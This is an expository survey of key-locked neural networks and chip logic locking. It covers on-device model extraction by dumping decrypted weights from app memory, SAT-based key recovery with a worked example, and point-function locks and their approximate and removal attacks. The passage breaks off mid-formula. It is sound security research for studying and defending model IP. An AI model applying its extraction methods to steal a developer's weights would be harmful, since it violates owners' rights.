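# Key-locked neural networks and the attacks that unlock them

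## What it means to lock a neural network

A key-locked neural network is a trained model whose weights anyone can copy but which works properly only with a secret key. The key is usually a string of bits stored in a tamper-resistant part of a chip. Someone who has the weights but not the key has a locked model, which gives poor or restricted results. The idea comes from logic locking, which chip designers use to stop factories from copying their circuits.

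A model needs a lock when it runs on hardware that its owner does not control. If a company runs a model on its own servers, customers send inputs and receive outputs, but the weights (the millions or billions of numbers set by training) stay on the servers. A face-recognition app that runs its model on the user's phone has to store the weights there. Developers accept this because the app then works offline, keeps the user's pictures on the device and needs fewer servers.

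*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. In 602 of these, or 41%, the model was stored in the app package as an ordinary readable file. The files were worth stealing, since Face++, a face recognition vendor, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for an offline licence.

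### Encryption and watermarking

An app can store its model file encrypted, but an ordinary processor cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the app decrypts them into memory first. Sun and colleagues used Frida, an off-the-shelf program for inspecting running apps, to copy large blocks of memory just before the app released them, when they held the whole model unencrypted. They triggered the machine-learning function in 29 apps with encrypted models and extracted models from 18 of them. The attack worked even on a lending app that had encrypted its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. Because many apps shared the same models, the 18 successful extractions exposed models used in 347 apps.

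When Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tried the method on several apps, it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. They attributed the failures to missing descriptions of the model's inputs and outputs and to unfamiliar decryption routines, and they got around the first problem by tracing the app's function calls. They consider theft from a device unsolvable in theory without system-level protection, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor area that the device's owner cannot read. An entire model could run inside a TEE, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, which proposes a lock for generative models, object that moving even just the sensitive computations there requires extra hardware, slows the model and runs into memory limits. They also find homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data, too computationally demanding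 for practical use. A lock needs much less from the protected hardware, which has to hold the key and do a small computation with it while the rest of the model runs outside the protected area.

Watermarking helps an owner prove theft after it has happened. In the version that Huang and colleagues regard as more practical, the owner modifies the model so that it gives a prearranged answer to certain trigger inputs, such as pictures with a small square in one corner. If a suspect product later gives the same odd answers, the owner has evidence of theft, but the owner cannot test a model that a thief uses only in private. *Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents both a "stain" to identify a model and a lock to make it unusable. The key to the lock is a secret pattern that the user inserts into each input image, so a lock does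 not have to rely on special hardware. A survey by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, also treats the two methods separately, because locking controls access to a model's value while watermarking supports attribution after deployment.

### Where a key can enter a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers and produces a new list, and one neuron computes each entry of the new list. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Call the result $z$. In many networks the neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive $z$ alone and turns a negative one into zero:

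$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

An input where $z$ is zero is a critical point of that neuron. The neuron passes a signal to the next layer on one side of this point and outputs zero on the other.

In HPNN, the 2020 scheme that applied logic locking to neural networks, a key bit $k$ determines whether the hardware reverses the sign of $z$ before the ReLU. A neuron with such a bit is called a protected neuron. For example, a protected neuron with weights 2 and −1, bias 1, and inputs 3 and 4 has $z = 6 - 4 + 1 = 3$. If $k = 0$, the neuron outputs 3, but if $k = 1$, the ReLU receives −3 and outputs 0. This difference affects every later layer. The key bit doesn't move the neuron's own critical points, where $z = 0$, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing.

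A key can also be a permutation, which records how someone reordered the neurons, rows or columns of a layer. The reordering leaves the value of every weight unchanged, but weights then multiply the wrong inputs. Sixteen neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

### The formal definition

For circuits, Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, define a locking scheme as a randomised procedure that takes a circuit and returns two things, a locked circuit and a key. The definition carries over to networks directly. Write $f(x)$ for the original model's output on input $x$, and $F(x, k)$ for the output of the locked model when someone applies key $k$. The lock is correct if the procedure's key $k^*$ satisfies

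$$F(x, k^*) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The procedure outputs the key instead of accepting one from the owner because in some schemes the key depends on what is being locked. Other keys may also satisfy the equation, and a thief could use any of them just as well as $k^*$. In schemes like HPNN, the owner trains the network with the key in place from the start, so there is no separate original, and $f$ means the trained network under the right key.

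Correctness protects only the legitimate user, since a function $F$ that ignores $k$ is correct but locks nothing. Security is much harder to define. Beerel and colleagues show that no scheme can meet a seemingly sensible definition from 2017, which required, in effect, that for every circuit an attacker with limited time should have only a tiny chance of reconstructing it. An attacker who looks at nothing and always submits the same circuit, say a particular adder, succeeds with certainty if the owner's circuit happens to be that adder. The stricter definition that Beerel and colleagues propose introduces chance after the attacker's method is settled. Someone picks two circuits that share whatever the scheme openly reveals, such as their size, and locks one of them at random, and the attacker must be unable to tell which one was locked.

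Some papers from 2025 and 2026 use "model locking" in a different sense, to mean making published weights hard to fine-tune (to train further on new material). Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, trace this usage to *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025). Sakamoto and colleagues' method, DLR-Lock, replaces blocks of a language model with deep stacks of thin layers that take far more memory to train. Anyone can run the resulting model at close to full quality without a key.

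### Four demands on a lock

A useful lock must do more than satisfy the equation. First, a wrong key must ruin the output. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of this for circuits. A key corrupts an input if the locked circuit's output on that input differs from the original's, and the key error rate is the fraction of all $2^n$ inputs that the key corrupts, where $n$ is the number of input bits. An image classifier has too many possible inputs to enumerate, so researchers try random wrong keys and measure how far accuracy falls on a test set.

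A wrong key does not always lower a locked network's accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, applied HPNN's sign-flipping lock with 64 key bits to two networks and averaged the accuracy under 16 random wrong keys. A small network for reading handwritten digits dropped from 98.1% to 10.4%, about what random guessing would give. An 18-layer image classifier scored 95.2% with the right key and 95.2% with the wrong ones. Both networks are locked by the formal definition, but a thief could use the second without finding the right key.

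The attacker must also be unable to infer the key, and a long key alone does not guarantee this. A 64-bit key has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, but if an attacker can test each bit separately, 64 tests are enough.

The lock must also resist removal. If the key only scrambles the pixels of an image before they enter an otherwise ordinary network, an attacker can discard the scrambling step and keep the network. Li and colleagues (2024) make this objection to several schemes that disguise a model's inputs, outputs or filters, because the key bits in them are unrelated to what the network learned. In HPNN, the owner trains the weights with the key in place to avoid this weakness.

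Finally, the lock has to use little computation, chip area and key storage, or the owner might as well use a TEE. In *LLA*, a lock with 7,168 key bits adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

These demands conflict. In *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption*, Zhou, Rezaei and Shen (2019) argued that the circuit locks of the time achieved at most two of three goals: a key that attackers cannot infer, a structure that reveals nothing, and low overhead. Attackers could infer the key in older designs, and the structure of newer ones revealed information.

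### What the attacker has

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The principle suits locked networks especially well because the owner intends to distribute the weights. The attacker therefore has the architecture and all the locked weights, and knows how the locking scheme works. Li and colleagues (2025) also allow for users, cloud providers and network operators working together as attackers.

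The attacker may also have an oracle, which is a working, unlocked copy of the model that they can query but not open. This is a modest assumption, since anyone who buys a licensed device has an oracle, and one licence is a small price for a model that the buyer can then copy without limit. An oracle-guided attack combines the locked weights with the oracle's outputs, while an oracle-less attack works without those outputs but may use some training data. Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has a small part of the training set. Their 2024 attack needs no training data, only inputs of the attacker's choosing and the numbers that the oracle returns.

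An oracle makes it harder for a lock to both ruin the output and hide the key. Suppose a wrong key spoils the output for a fraction $e$ of all inputs. A random query rules that key out with probability $e$, so the key remains possible after $q$ independent queries with probability $(1-e)^q$. If $e$ is one half, ten queries leave about one wrong key in a thousand. If $e$ is one in four billion, a billion random queries will probably not rule the key out, but a thief could use it and almost never get a wrong output. Zhou, Rezaei and Shen treat this as a separate dilemma, between the number of queries an attack needs and the number of errors a wrong key causes.

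By assumption, the attacker cannot read the key from the hardware. The chip might keep it in tamper-proof memory, or derive it from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. Chhotaray and Shrimpton, in *Hardening Circuit-Design IP Against Reverse-Engineering Attacks*, make the same assumption for circuits, since otherwise a thief could buy one working chip, open it and read the key from its memory. They leave the defence against that to specialists in hardware shielding. Li and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker cannot run an unauthorised model on the licensed chip. Without this assumption, an attacker could load a one-neuron network of their own design onto a chip with a sign-flipping lock, see from the output whether the chip had reversed the sign, and work out the key bit by bit.

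Chhotaray and Shrimpton also separate two goals that earlier work on circuits often treated as one. Key recovery means finding the secret key or another key that gives the same function. Function recovery means obtaining the function by any route. An attacker who recovers the key also has the function, but an attacker can also use a bypass to get a usable circuit or model without ever learning the key. Chhotaray and Shrimpton point out that most research had concentrated on protecting the key, although the owner's real concern is the function. The two goals differ more for neural networks, because a thief rarely needs the exact original and can sell a copy that is nearly as accurate.

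### Measuring an attack

Li and colleagues (2024) report each attack's accuracy, fidelity, running time and number of queries to the oracle. Accuracy is the share of a test set that the attacker's copy answers correctly. For language models, the usual substitutes are scores on broad multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Fidelity is the share of the key that the attacker has recovered correctly.

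Accuracy and fidelity mean little without a baseline. On the 18-layer classifier with 64 key bits, one of the attacks in the 2024 paper produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, but random keys did equally well. Its fidelity was 57.8%, while guessing each bit at random would average 50%. The fidelity baseline is much lower for permutation keys. *LLA* counts the protected neurons that an attack puts back in their original places, and by default it shuffles them in groups of 16. A random order leaves one neuron per group in place on average, so guessing scores about 6%. A fidelity of 38% for a permutation key therefore represents far more knowledge of the key than 57.8% does for a string of bits.

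High fidelity is useful for more than piracy. An attacker with an exact copy of a model can spend as long as they like searching for inputs that fool it, then use those inputs against someone else's system that runs the same model. The number of queries matters because an oracle takes time to answer and its owner may limit or charge for access.

These figures should be compared with what the attacker would spend by ignoring the lock. With enough money, anyone can train an equivalent model from nothing or distil one, which means training a new network to imitate a working model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues put the two costs at the same order of magnitude and note that no defence can hold against an attacker who can afford them. They were writing about locks on fine-tuning, but the limit also applies to key locks, although distillation then requires an oracle because the locked weights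 alone give spoiled outputs. Li and colleagues (2025), whose design places every key bit in a single block of the model, concede that an attacker with enough computing power could distil a replacement for that block and keep the rest.

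## Locked circuits and the SAT attack, 2008 to 2015

Most companies that design chips do not make them. An advanced chip factory, or foundry, costs billions of dollars to build and run, so designers send their finished layouts to an outside foundry, usually in another country. In *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking, Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues (2019) put the number of such companies at about 1,350, including Qualcomm and Broadcom.

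A foundry needs a chip's complete layout to make it, so a dishonest foundry can produce more chips than the customer ordered and sell the extras. It can also use the layout to reconstruct the netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the wires between them, and reuse the design in other products. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014), Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran put the industry's losses from these and related attacks at $4 billion a year and noted that few countries had strict laws against copying a chip design.

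Other defences do not protect a design from the foundry. Camouflaging, for example, makes different gates look alike under a microscope. This can mislead a customer who takes a chip apart, but the foundry has to know which gates it is making. With logic locking, the foundry makes a circuit that does not work properly until someone loads a key, and the designer keeps the key.

### EPIC and the XOR key gate

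Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced logic locking in *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". Their lock consists of XOR gates, which take two bits and output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The designer cuts a wire inside the circuit and inserts an XOR gate that combines the wire's signal with a key bit. If the key bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the signal is inverted. HPNN later used key bits in the same way to keep or flip the sign of a number.

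If the designer used only XOR gates, the correct key would be all zeros. The designer can also use XNOR gates, which pass the signal when the key bit is 1 and invert it when the bit is 0, but the type of each gate reveals its key bit. To hide the key, the designer adds inverters, since an XOR gate followed by an inverter needs a key bit of 1, just like an XNOR gate. Design software then merges the new inverters into the surrounding logic, so the attacker cannot tell which inverters belonged to the original circuit.

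The tutorial *Logic Locking* (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019) shows why this matters with a deliberately bad lock that uses AND and OR gates in place of XOR gates. An AND gate passes its signal only if the key bit is 1, so anyone who sees an AND gate on a key wire can tell that the correct bit is 1 without running the circuit.

EPIC also included a way to activate chips at the foundry without revealing the key, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe. When a chip first powers up, it generates its own public and private cryptographic keys. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the unlocking key, signs the result and sends it back. Only that chip can decrypt the message, so the designer controls how many chips work. But all the chips have the same locked circuit and need the same unlocking key. A foundry that learned this key could unlock any number of extra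 chips, so the scheme's security depends on how well the gates hide it.

### Where to put the key gates

EPIC placed its key gates at random, and many of them had little effect. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran inserted one XOR gate into C17, a test circuit with five inputs and two outputs. With the wrong key bit, the circuit still gave the right output on most of its 32 possible inputs. Later gates often block an error. For instance, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the other input. Several wrong key bits can also cancel each other out.

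Engineers who test chips for defects have the same difficulty, because a wire stuck at 0 or 1 shows up only on inputs that carry its effect to an output. The Air Force Research Laboratory report therefore used fault-testing software to choose places for the key gates. For each wire, the software runs 1,000 random inputs and computes

$$\text{fault impact} = P_0 O_0 + P_1 O_1.$$

Here $P_0$ is the number of inputs for which a fault holding the wire at 0 changes the output, and $O_0$ is the total number of output bits it changes. $P_1$ and $O_1$ are the same counts for a wire stuck at 1. The designer puts a key gate on the wire with the highest score, recalculates the scores with that gate in place, and repeats.

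The goal was a lock in which a wrong key flips half of the output bits. If a wrong key flipped all of them, an attacker could recover the correct output by inverting every bit. On the benchmark circuit S9234, 118 randomly placed XOR gates flipped 14% of the output bits, while 39 gates placed using fault analysis flipped 50%. On average, fault analysis reached the goal with about a quarter as many gates as random placement.

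This improved output corruption but did not directly hide the key. *Security analysis of logic obfuscation* (Rajendran, Pino and colleagues, 2012) had already shown that an attacker could find an EPIC key in time proportional to its length. The attacker treats one unknown key bit as if it were a defect and uses ordinary chip-testing software to find an input that carries the bit's value to an output. Applying this input to a working chip reveals the bit, and the attacker moves on to the next.

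As a countermeasure, Rajendran and colleagues placed key gates so that they interfere with one another. Consider a circuit that computes

$$(a \oplus k_1) \land (b \oplus k_2),$$

where $\oplus$ means XOR and $\land$ means AND. The output depends on $k_1$ only when $b \oplus k_2$ is 1, and the attacker cannot be sure of that without knowing $k_2$. The same obstacle protects $k_2$. An attacker who works on one bit at a time makes no progress, and must consider the two bits together.

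### What a SAT solver does

A SAT solver can consider all the key bits together. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Take the formula

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c),$$

where $\lor$ means OR and $\lnot$ means NOT. Setting $a$ to true and $b$ to false satisfies it, whatever $c$ is. For any formula, the solver either returns values that work or proves that none exist.

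A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible combinations of values, and no known method is fast on every formula. In practice, solvers avoid trying most combinations by picking a value for one variable, working out which other values follow, and going back when they reach a contradiction. Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle practical problems with millions of variables. Chip designers were already using these solvers to check that two circuits compute the same function.

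To turn a circuit into a formula, the attacker gives each wire a variable and adds a few conditions for each gate. For an AND gate with inputs $c$ and $d$ and output $e$, the conditions are

$$(\lnot c \lor \lnot d \lor e) \land (c \lor \lnot e) \land (d \lor \lnot e).$$

Together they hold exactly when $e$ is the correct output for $c$ and $d$. The extra variables for internal wires keep the formula short, whereas a direct translation from inputs to outputs can grow exponentially.

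### How the attack finds a key

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, used a SAT solver and a working chip to find the keys of locked circuits. Guin and Subramanyan explain why the attack would fail if it only recorded the chip's outputs for many random inputs and had the solver find a key that reproduces them all. Some inputs produce the same output under every key, so they do not help identify the right one. Two keys can also agree on every recorded input and differ on the next, so the attacker cannot tell when to stop.

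In the SAT attack, the solver chooses the inputs. The attacker writes a formula for two copies of the locked circuit, which receive the same input $x$ but have separate keys, $k_A$ and $k_B$. The formula also requires the two copies to give different outputs. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Run the solver to find an input $x$ and two keys that satisfy the formula. This $x$ is a distinguishing input, since the two keys give different outputs on it.
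2. Apply $x$ to the oracle and record the answer $y$.
3. Add a condition to the formula that both keys must give $y$ on input $x$.

After $q$ queries, with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_q$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_q$, the solver is looking for an $x$, $k_A$ and $k_B$ such that

$$F(x, k_A) \neq F(x, k_B) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x_i, k_A) = F(x_i, k_B) = y_i \ \text{ for every } i \le q.$$

Two keys that disagree on an input cannot both match the oracle, so each query rules out at least one of them. Because the number of keys is finite, the solver eventually proves that no distinguishing input remains. The attacker then uses the solver to find any key that fits all the recorded answers.

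This key $k$ must be correct. The oracle runs on the owner's key $k^*$, so $k^*$ fits every answer. If $k$ and $k^*$ gave different outputs on some input, that input would distinguish two keys that both fit the answers, but the solver has just proved that no such input exists. Hence $F(x, k) = F(x, k^*) = f(x)$ for every $x$, including inputs the attacker never tried.

The recovered key may still differ from the owner's. For example, if a wire has two XOR key gates in a row, setting both key bits to 1 inverts the signal twice, which has the same effect as setting both to 0.

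### A worked example

Suppose that the original circuit computes $a \land b$, and that the designer locks it with two XOR gates, one on the wire for $a$ and one on the output:

$$F(a, b, k_1, k_2) = ((a \oplus k_1) \land b) \oplus k_2.$$

The correct key is 00, written with $k_1$ first. The table gives the output for every input and key.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Oracle | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
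|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker can calculate the four key columns from the locked circuit but does not know the oracle column. In the first round, the solver might return the input (0, 0) with the keys 00 and 01, which give 0 and 1. The oracle outputs 0. On this input, $b$ is 0, so the AND gate outputs 0 and the circuit's output is $k_2$. The new condition is therefore $k_2 = 0$. It removes key 01 and also key 11, which the solver did not return.

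Keys 00 and 10 remain. They agree on (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the solver has to choose one of the other two inputs. Suppose it chooses (0, 1), where key 00 gives 0 and key 10 gives 1. The oracle returns 0, which rules out key 10. In the third round, the solver finds no distinguishing input, because only key 00 is left.

The attacker has found the key with two queries, without testing (1, 1), the only input on which the original circuit outputs 1. An attacker who tried only (0, 0) and (1, 0) would still not know $k_1$, because both inputs rule out the same two keys.

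### The 2015 results

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the attack on 441 circuits locked with six published schemes. They recovered working keys for 418, or 95%, and found all six schemes vulnerable. They also devised a "partial-break" algorithm, which can reveal some key bits when the full attack fails.

The keys were far too long to guess. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, cite the 2015 study for six benchmark circuits locked with interfering key gates, the design meant to stop attackers from isolating single bits:

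| Circuit | Output bits | Key bits | Rounds of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 7 | 80 | 24 |
| c880 | 32 | 192 | 76 |
| c1355 | 32 | 137 | 29 |
| c1908 | 25 | 220 | 110 |
| c3540 | 22 | 167 | 40 |
| c5315 | 123 | 231 | 55 |

In every row, the attack took fewer rounds than the key has bits. Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo write that SAT attacks can reveal a key in seconds, but note that researchers usually test locks and attacks on small benchmark circuits.

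El Massad and colleagues developed a similar attack on camouflaged chips in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging*. A camouflaged chip is equivalent to a locked chip whose key specifies the true type of each disguised gate. Earlier work had estimated that identifying the gates would take an attacker years, but El Massad and colleagues did it in minutes on the same benchmark circuits, also using off-the-shelf SAT solvers. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) credits both groups with breaking logic locking.

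Zhou, Jiang and Kong remark in *CycSAT* that the attack's success surprised many people but should not have, since all the existing schemes inserted key gates by ad hoc methods. None of the placement rules came with a proof that finding the key was hard. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran acknowledged in 2014 that such a proof would depend on the particular design, and thought it might not be practical to produce one for every design.

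### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the locked circuit's netlist and has to know which inputs belong to the key. A foundry can extract the netlist from the layout files. A customer can obtain it by removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each one, which some companies sell as a service. The key inputs are easy to identify because they connect to the tamper-proof memory.

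The attacker also needs a working chip to use as the oracle, and a foundry may have no way to get one if its customer never sells the chips.

Access to the chip's internal registers is a stronger assumption. Registers store bits from one clock tick to the next, so a chip's output usually depends on earlier inputs as well. The SAT attack, as described above, works on circuits without memory. To apply it to a real product, the attacker uses the scan chain, a test interface that links the registers so engineers can set and read them. The logic between the registers then behaves like a circuit without memory, with the registers as extra inputs and outputs. Zhou, Jiang and Kong state this assumption explicitly.

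The Air Force Research Laboratory report had considered an attacker who buys a working chip but dismissed the threat because it expected designers to disable the scan chain after testing, leaving the attacker with only the chip's external inputs and outputs. The 95% success rate applies to attackers who have scan access. Disabling the scan chain makes the attack harder but not impossible, since later versions of the attack search for a sequence of inputs instead of a single one.

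Finally, the SAT attack requires the locked design to be a set of logic gates that a solver can handle. Neural networks do arithmetic on millions of fractional numbers, so the attack does not apply directly to them.

### Why so few queries are enough

The attack on c880, whose 192-bit key has about $6 \times 10^{57}$ possible values, took 76 rounds. The oracle answered 77 queries, one in each round except the last and two at the start, when the original program tries the all-zeros and all-ones inputs. If only one key was left at the end, each answer cut the number of remaining keys by a factor of more than five on average.

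Zhong and Guin show how this happens with a small locked circuit that has one output and a three-bit key. Each answer from the oracle gives an equation relating the key bits. The first answer, for instance, means that $k_0$ is 0 exactly when $k_1$ is 0 and $k_2$ is 1. Four of the eight possible keys satisfy this equation, two of those satisfy the next one, and only the correct key, 001, also satisfies the third, even though no equation alone determines any bit. When Zhong and Guin added a second output that also depended on $k_2$, two queries were enough to find the key.

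Some of the oracle's answers are much more informative than others. If an OR gate outputs 0, both of its inputs must be 0, whereas an output of 1 leaves three possibilities. Similarly, if an AND gate outputs 1, both of its inputs must be 1. In a four-bit example with an OR gate at the output, the oracle's first answer was 1 and ruled out only 2 of the 15 wrong keys. The second was 0 and ruled out the other 13.

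Zhong and Guin also measured how the number of rounds grows with key length. They took single-output sections from standard benchmark circuits and added XOR and XNOR key gates one at a time. Across nine sections, the number of rounds rose roughly linearly, though the number of possible keys doubled with every added bit. Sometimes a longer key took fewer rounds to find. In one section of c432, a 76-bit key took 138 rounds, but adding one bit reduced this to 98 because the solver happened to choose more informative inputs.

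These measurements show that for ordinary XOR locks, a longer key mostly adds a modest number of queries, though designers had assumed it would make the attacker's work exponentially harder. Locks that strongly corrupt the output help the attacker, because each query then rules out more wrong keys.

The attack's running time depends on how hard each formula is to solve as well as on the number of queries, since each round gives the solver a new and longer formula. Zhong and Guin found that on c6288, a multiplier circuit, the number of rounds still grew in line with the key's length, but the solver spent most of its time on the final round, proving that no distinguishing input was left. A lock could therefore resist the attack by making each formula hard to solve, even if few queries would be enough.

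The 2015 experiments also turned up a circuit that needed too many queries. The test set included multipliers and a circuit for the DES encryption standard, but the most resistant circuit was a much smaller one, c2670. Guin and Subramanyan trace its resistance to a tree of AND gates with a key gate on each input:

$$(x_1 \oplus k_1) \land (x_2 \oplus k_2) \land \dots \land (x_N \oplus k_N).$$

This tree extends the earlier two-bit example of interfering key gates to $N$ bits. Under any key, it outputs 1 on exactly one of its $2^N$ inputs. When the attacker tries an input and gets 0, that rules out only the one key that would have given 1. The attack therefore needs about $2^N/2$ queries on average, or about two billion for 32 bits. The drawback is that a wrong key gives the wrong output on only two inputs, one where it outputs 1 instead of 0 and one where it outputs 0 instead of 1. Within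 a year, designers were adding structures like this to their circuits to resist the SAT attack.

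## SAT-resistant locks and how they were broken, 2016 to 2026

A designer can slow the SAT attack by making it need more queries or by making each formula take longer to solve. SARLock and Anti-SAT, both from 2016, increase the number of queries. Each adds a small block to an otherwise unchanged circuit. The block compares the input with the key and produces a flip signal. Whenever the signal is 1, an XOR gate inverts one of the circuit's outputs.

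### SARLock and Anti-SAT

Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, describe both blocks with a point function $P(x, k)$, which is 1 if the input $x$ equals the key $k$ and 0 otherwise. SARLock's flip signal is 1 only when the input equals the key and the key is wrong:

$$P(x, k) \land (k \neq k^*).$$

In a locked circuit with three input bits and the correct key 101, key 000 gives the wrong output only on input 000, and key 110 only on input 110. Querying the oracle on 000 therefore rules out key 000 and no other, so the attack needs one query for each of the seven wrong keys, or $2^n - 1$ queries for $n$ bits. In *Late Breaking Results*, Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024) ran the SAT attack on SARLock and counted 255 queries for an 8-bit key and 4,095 for a 12-bit key. At a billion queries per second, a 64-bit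 key would take 585 years.

Anti-SAT has a key of $2n$ bits in two halves, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and its flip signal is 1 when the input $x$ equals $k_1$ but not $k_2$. If the halves match, the signal is always 0, so every such key is correct. The designer can mix XOR and XNOR gates where the key enters so that the correct halves no longer look identical. Each query rules out the wrong keys whose first half equals the input. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with four input bits, where there are 240 wrong keys and each query removes 15, so the attacker has to try all 16 inputs.

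*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) counts exactly how many keys remain possible after each query. Thornton locked an eight-bit adder with 24 key bits in three ways and queried it with random inputs. With a point-function lock, each query removed one key, leaving 16,776,916 of the original 16,777,216 after 300 queries. With interfering key gates, eight queries left a single key. With randomly placed key gates, the count stopped at 8,192 because the remaining keys all gave the same function, so 13 of the 24 key bits added no protection.

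### Query count against output corruption

Like the AND tree in c2670, a point-function lock barely corrupts the output when the key is wrong. A thief who loads a random 32-bit key into a SARLock circuit gets a wrong output for about one in 4.3 billion inputs.

Liu and colleagues proved a general relation between the two quantities. Imagine a table with a row for each input and a column for each wrong key, with a mark wherever that key gives the wrong output on that input. The share of marks in a column is the key's error rate. The share of marks in a row is the fraction of wrong keys that a query on that input would rule out. Both shares have the same average, $e$, because they count the same marks. An average query therefore removes at most a fraction $e$ of the wrong keys, and the expected number of queries satisfies

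$$E[\text{queries}] \ge \frac{1}{e}.$$

For SARLock, $e$ is $2^{-n}$ and the bound is $2^n$. The argument holds for typical solver inputs, so an attacker who finds an unusually revealing one can finish sooner.

A lock with a high average error can still resist the attack for many queries, because the bound only sets a minimum, which is two queries when $e$ is one half. Zhou and Zhang used this fact in a generalised version of Anti-SAT. They let the sets of keys that different inputs rule out overlap, which raises the average error, but ensured that each input also rules out one key that no other input does. The SAT attack therefore still needs all $2^n$ inputs. However, each of these keys gives the wrong output on only one input, so the lock still has many wrong keys that work almost perfectly.

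A standard argument from learning theory shows that every such lock must have them. Suppose the key has $m$ bits. A key with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives $q$ random queries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$, and there are at most $2^m$ such keys. The chance that any of them survives is below $\delta$ once

$$q \ge \frac{m \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a 128-bit key, about 9,600 queries are enough to ensure, with 99.9% probability, that any key still consistent with the answers is right on at least 99% of inputs. A lock can force an attacker to make exponentially many queries to find the exact key, but not to find one that works on nearly all inputs.

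The attacker still has to compute a key that fits the answers, which could take a long time. Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*, used results from learning theory to show that, for large classes of circuits, no lock can make approximation exponentially hard for an attacker with an oracle. They also proved that a designer can guarantee protection against exact recovery with a moderate increase in circuit size.

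### AppSAT and approximate keys

Point functions barely corrupted the output, so designers combined them with ordinary XOR key gates. In such a compound lock, the XOR gates corrupt the output and the point function keeps the SAT attack from finishing.

Shamsi, Meade and colleagues attacked these locks with AppSAT, which runs the SAT attack but pauses at regular intervals to test its current key on random inputs. Wherever the key gives a wrong output, AppSAT adds the oracle's answer to the formula as a condition. It stops when the error stays below a threshold for several tests in a row. The random tests quickly expose wrong settings of the XOR gates, because these cause errors on many inputs. AppSAT recovered the XOR part of the key perfectly in 68 of 71 benchmark circuits that combined Anti-SAT with random XOR gates. This left only the point function, which makes the circuit wrong on a tiny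 fraction of inputs.

Whether such a circuit is good enough depends on what it does. Liu and colleagues simulated a 32-bit 80386 processor with a locked multiplier and ran nine general-purpose programs and five image-recognition tasks on it under approximately correct keys. They used stripped-functionality locking, a later scheme that lets the designer choose how often a wrong key causes errors. To visibly reduce accuracy on the most error-tolerant tasks, they had to weaken the lock until the SAT attack needed no more than about 1,000 rounds, which takes minutes. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* similarly concludes that an attacker with only some of the correct key bits could still get acceptable results from hardware that trades some accuracy for efficiency, including neural network accelerators.

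Liu and colleagues responded with Strong Anti-SAT, which concentrates errors on inputs that matter to the application. Every wrong key corrupts the output for at least one of $m$ such critical inputs, while other inputs rarely produce errors. If the solver picks inputs at random, the attack takes about $(2^n + m)/2$ queries. But the $m$ critical inputs together rule out every wrong key, so an attacker who could guess them from typical workloads would need only $m$ queries.

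### Removal and bypass

An attacker can also disable the lock without finding the key. SARLock and Anti-SAT keep the original circuit intact, so an attacker who finds the flip signal can replace it with a constant 0 and recover the exact original function.

In Anti-SAT, the flip signal is easy to find because it comes from an AND gate with very unusual inputs. Zhou and Zhang define a wire's skew as the probability that it carries a 1, minus one half. For random inputs and keys, an ordinary coin-flip signal has skew 0. One half of the Anti-SAT block is an AND of $n$ bits, with skew $2^{-n} - \tfrac12$, and the other half is a NAND, with skew $\tfrac12 - 2^{-n}$. The final gate therefore receives two signals whose skews differ by

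$$1 - 2^{1-n},$$

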